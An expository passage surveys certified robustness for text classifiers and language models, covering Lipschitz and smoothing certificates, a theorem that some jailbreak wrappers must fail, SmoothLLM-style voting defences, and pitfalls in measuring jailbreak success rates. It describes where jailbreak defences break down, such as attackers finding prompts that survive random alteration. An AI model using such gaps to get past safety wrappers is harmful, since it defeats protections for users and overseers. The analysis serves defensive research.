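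3. The network adds up the vectors at all positions and computes each class's score from the sum. The lead over a rival changes by at most the distance so far times the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

Suppose E is 2, the norms of the convolution's matrices add up to 1.5, and the final weights contribute a factor of 0.5. One edit then changes the lead by at most 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. A lead of 4 certifies robustness to two edits, because 4/1.5 is about 2.67, which rounds down to two.

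Unlike with images, a computer can try every possible attack on a text when the attacker is limited to one edit. For the two datasets whose counts Abad Rocamora and colleagues report, this meant trying up to 85,686 altered versions of a text. Trying them all gives the true attack success rate, which the table compares with the certified limit. Two edits can produce billions of versions, so the table instead gives the measured success rate of a strong attack. For each dataset, the table uses the network that certified the most texts at one edit.

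| Test set | Clean accuracy | One edit: true rate | One edit: certified limit | Two edits: measured rate | Two edits: certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 17.0% | 48.1% | 37.9% | 81.4% |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.7% | 35.1% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 97.4% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 74.6% | 9.6% | 57.9% | 19.8% | 92.1% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 6.1% | 6.8% | 19.1% | 23.1% |

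The limits are close to the attack results only on Fake-News, where the comparison used just 50 texts. On the other datasets, they are at least twice the true rate for one edit and guarantee little for two edits.

The networks also lose much of their accuracy. With ordinary training, the same SST-2 architecture reached 86% to 89% accuracy but certified nothing. Dividing each layer's output by its Lipschitz constant made certification possible but reduced accuracy to between 63% and 67%, compared with 55.7% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

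LipsLev does not cover modern language models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles: nobody has computed a Lipschitz constant for tokenizers that group characters, transformers perform poorly on raw characters, and attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

Randomized smoothing avoids these obstacles. Huang and colleagues delete random words from many copies of a text, classify what remains with RoBERTa, a transformer, and take a vote. Suppose the method deletes each word with probability 90%, and the correct class gets 95% of the votes. If an attacker inserts one word, the method deletes it from 90% of copies, which then look exactly like copies of the original text. The correct class therefore keeps at least 0.9 × 95% of the votes, and after six insertions at least 0.9⁶ × 95% = 50.5%. Replacements do slightly more damage, so with two classes the certificate covers any five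 edits.

Huang and colleagues adapt the deletion rate to the length of the text. Their average certified radius ranges from about one word on Yelp reviews to 12 words on emails in a spam-detection test. The emails average 228 words, so a complete rewrite is far outside the radius.

An attacker who can make n edits can turn a text of n words into any other text of n words. A certificate for n edits would therefore require the classifier to give all of those texts the same answer, and a better proof would not remove that requirement.

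### A bound that excludes jailbreaks

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves that vulnerability is at most 1 minus robustness. Robustness R is the share of inputs for which a system's decision stays the same under every change within a budget ε. Vulnerability V is the probability that an attack drawn from a given collection causes an undesirable output. The proof has three steps:

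1. Assume the system never produces an undesirable output without an attack. A successful attack must then change its decision.
2. Assume every attack stays within ε. The decision then changes somewhere within the budget, so the input does not count towards R.
3. Attacks can therefore succeed only on the remaining share of inputs, which gives V ≤ 1 − R.

If the system produces undesirable outputs on a share β of inputs even without an attack, the bound becomes V ≤ β + 1 − R. With R = 80% and β = 3%, for example, V is at most 23%.

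The bound is essentially the upper end of the earlier bracket around the true rate, and it requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor Gaussian data. R is again difficult to find, since running attacks can only overestimate it.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection violate the assumption in step 2, and Maloyan explicitly excludes them from the theorem. A system might keep its decision under every two-character edit and still fail whenever someone rewrites the prompt. For these attacks, Maloyan proposes a fitted curve,

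V ≈ min{1, c·(1 − R + η)^a},

where η is the average probability that an attack exceeds the budget. The values of c and a come from data on known attacks and can differ between models, so the thesis presents the curve as an empirical regularity instead of a bound.

The theorem also requires a discrete decision, such as the verdict of a model that grades other models' answers. For free text, Maloyan measures how much a change to the prompt shifts the model's next-token probabilities, averaged along one fixed answer. This average can be small even when an attack succeeds. If the attack shifts the first token's probabilities by the maximum amount in a 200-token refusal but leaves the rest unchanged, the average shift is only 0.5% of the maximum. Maloyan leaves a rigorous bound for free text as an open problem.

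### The defence trilemma

A different theorem appears to show that some attacks on language models must succeed. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, functions that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Let D(x) be the rewritten version of prompt x, and let f(x) be a continuous score for how harmful the model's response to x is. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The theorem concerns three properties of a wrapper:

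- Continuity: similar prompts have similar rewritten versions.
- Utility: D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt x.

No wrapper can have all three if both safe and unsafe prompts exist and the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece. The proof is short:

1. Because the space is in one piece, the safe region has an edge. Some prompt z on this edge has a score of exactly τ, and there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to it.
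2. D leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves z unchanged.
3. The score after rewriting is f(D(z)) = τ, which is not below τ, so D is not complete.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory with the proof assistant Lean. Whether it matters for real systems depends on the premises.

The failure can be harmless. Suppose prompts are numbers between 0 and 1, the score is f(x) = x and the threshold is τ = 0.5. The wrapper D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and keeps every score at or below 0.5. It is incomplete only because some scores equal 0.5 exactly. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has no practical consequence if responses at the threshold are benign.

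The theorem does not hold if the wrapper may lose a little utility. In the same example, D(x) = 0.9 × min(x, 0.5) changes the score of a safe prompt by less than 0.05 and keeps every score at or below 0.45. Bhatt and colleagues prove a version for wrappers that approximately preserve the scores of safe prompts, but it guarantees only that some score is no further from τ than the allowed change, and that score may be on the safe side of τ.

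The theorem assumes that the defence is continuous, so it does not cover a common kind of filter, which blocks a prompt once its estimated risk passes a threshold. Such a filter can leave every safe prompt unchanged and replace every unsafe one with a fixed harmless prompt. The theorem also does not apply to safety training or to filters on the model's output.

Real prompts are separate strings of characters, so they do not form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a continuous function on a connected space can match any finite set of observed scores. This is true, but the edge prompt z may then be a point that corresponds to no text. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete wrapper that preserves utility must map two different prompts to the same one. The blocking filter does this, so the finite version does not show that any attack succeeds.

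Another of their theorems gives a condition under which some prompts stay strictly unsafe after D rewrites them. Let G be the steepest slope of f at z, K the Lipschitz constant of D, and ℓ the largest change in score per unit of distance that D's rewriting causes. Since D leaves z in place, it can move a prompt at distance r from z by at most (K + 1)r, which lowers the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)r. If G > ℓ(K + 1), some prompts near z start too far above τ for D to make them safe. This condition holds only for wrappers whose rewriting lowers the score too little per unit of distance, so the theorem does not show that every wrapper has this weakness.

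Bhatt and colleagues tested this theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a grid that sorted prompts by how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. Of 82 occupied cells, 66 were unsafe. One test used a wrapper that changes nothing, so those 66 cells stayed unsafe. In a more informative test, the wrapper moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which the score falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe. All three did, and 65 others were also unsafe. A discontinuous wrapper that could move prompts up to eight cells left none unsafe.

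The paper also gives a lower bound on the volume of prompts with scores between τ − w and τ, where w is the width of this band (the paper writes it as ε, but it is a difference in scores, not a perturbation budget). If f has Lipschitz constant L, the score changes by at most w/4 within a distance w/(4L). A ball of that radius around a prompt in the middle of the band therefore lies entirely inside it. In n dimensions, the band's volume is at least

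Vₙ·(w/4L)ⁿ,

where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

With w/4L = 0.1 and n = 100, the second factor is 0.1¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. V₁₀₀ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which reduces the bound to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Language models' embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, which would make the bound even smaller.

A lower bound this small is compatible with almost any attack success rate. The band also contains no strictly unsafe prompts, since its scores do not exceed τ. Even a bound on the volume of unsafe prompts would not give a success rate, because attackers search for prompts that work instead of sampling at random.

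### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. The defence makes N copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and refuses if at least half of the copies fail to produce a jailbreak. Let α be the probability that one altered copy leads to a refusal. The probability that the whole system refuses is then

the sum over t ≥ N/2 of C(N, t)·α^t·(1 − α)^(N−t),

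where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The result depends mainly on whether α is above or below one half:

| Refusal probability for one copy (α) | System refuses, 10 copies | System refuses, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 83.4% | 98.3% |
| 0.4 | 36.7% | 2.7% |

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs each altered copy, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it. They prove that any defence of this kind refuses with probability at least 1 − δ if

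α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

The bound gives a 95% guarantee when α is at least 0.89 with 10 copies, or at least 0.62 with 100. The paper calls this bound tight, but with 10 copies the exact sum reaches 95% when α is about 0.70.

A larger problem is that α depends on the prompt the attacker sends. The image certificate limits how far the vote share can fall within a radius, but the prompt theorem has no radius and does not bound how α changes from one prompt to another. If an attacker finds a harmful prompt that usually works even after alteration, α is below one half for that prompt, and extra copies make the attack more reliable.

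*SmoothLLM* obtains a value for α by assuming that the attacker's added text stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Attack success fell gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero. In one fitted curve, the success rate was still about 10% after ten changes and levelled off near 4%.

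Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that the attack fails with a certain probability once k characters have changed. For one attack on Llama 2, their fit implies a failure probability of 95% after six changes, but another attack would need more changes to fail as often. Their guarantee thus depends on data from known attacks and assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

Lin, Niu and colleagues instead assume that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, where q is the share of the prompt that the defence alters. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but Lipschitz continuity would give α(q) ≤ α(0) + Lq, which limits how fast α can rise, and their argument needs a minimum rate of increase. If α stays at zero however much of the prompt the defence alters, the Lipschitz condition holds for every positive L, but the inequality they assume does not.

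### Measuring attack success on language models

No proved bound limits the success of attackers who can write any prompt, so researchers measure it by experiment. They take a set of harmful requests, run one or more attacks on each, and have a person or another model judge whether each response counts as a success. The result applies only to those requests, attacks and judging rules. These experiments have no perturbation budget comparable to ε, though the number of tries plays a similar role.

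Maloyan, for example, attacked language models that grade other models' answers. The attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. A majority vote among seven different models reduced this to 19.3%, but a measured rate does not set an upper limit on attack success.

The choice of test requests can distort the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published evaluation in which requests about political activities had the highest success rate, above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They argue that this finding is misleading because the requests did not represent prompts whose answers would violate the company's policy, and answering a harmless question is not a failure.

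Judging responses is also difficult. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that distinguishes responses that only break a safeguard from those that also contain informative and reliable content. A model may agree to help with a harmful request and then give useless instructions, which one judge might count as a successful attack and another as a failed one.

Judging errors distort the reported success rate most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 2% of attempts truly succeed, and a judge recognizes 90% of the successes but counts 5% of the failures as successes. The reported rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, more than three times the actual rate.
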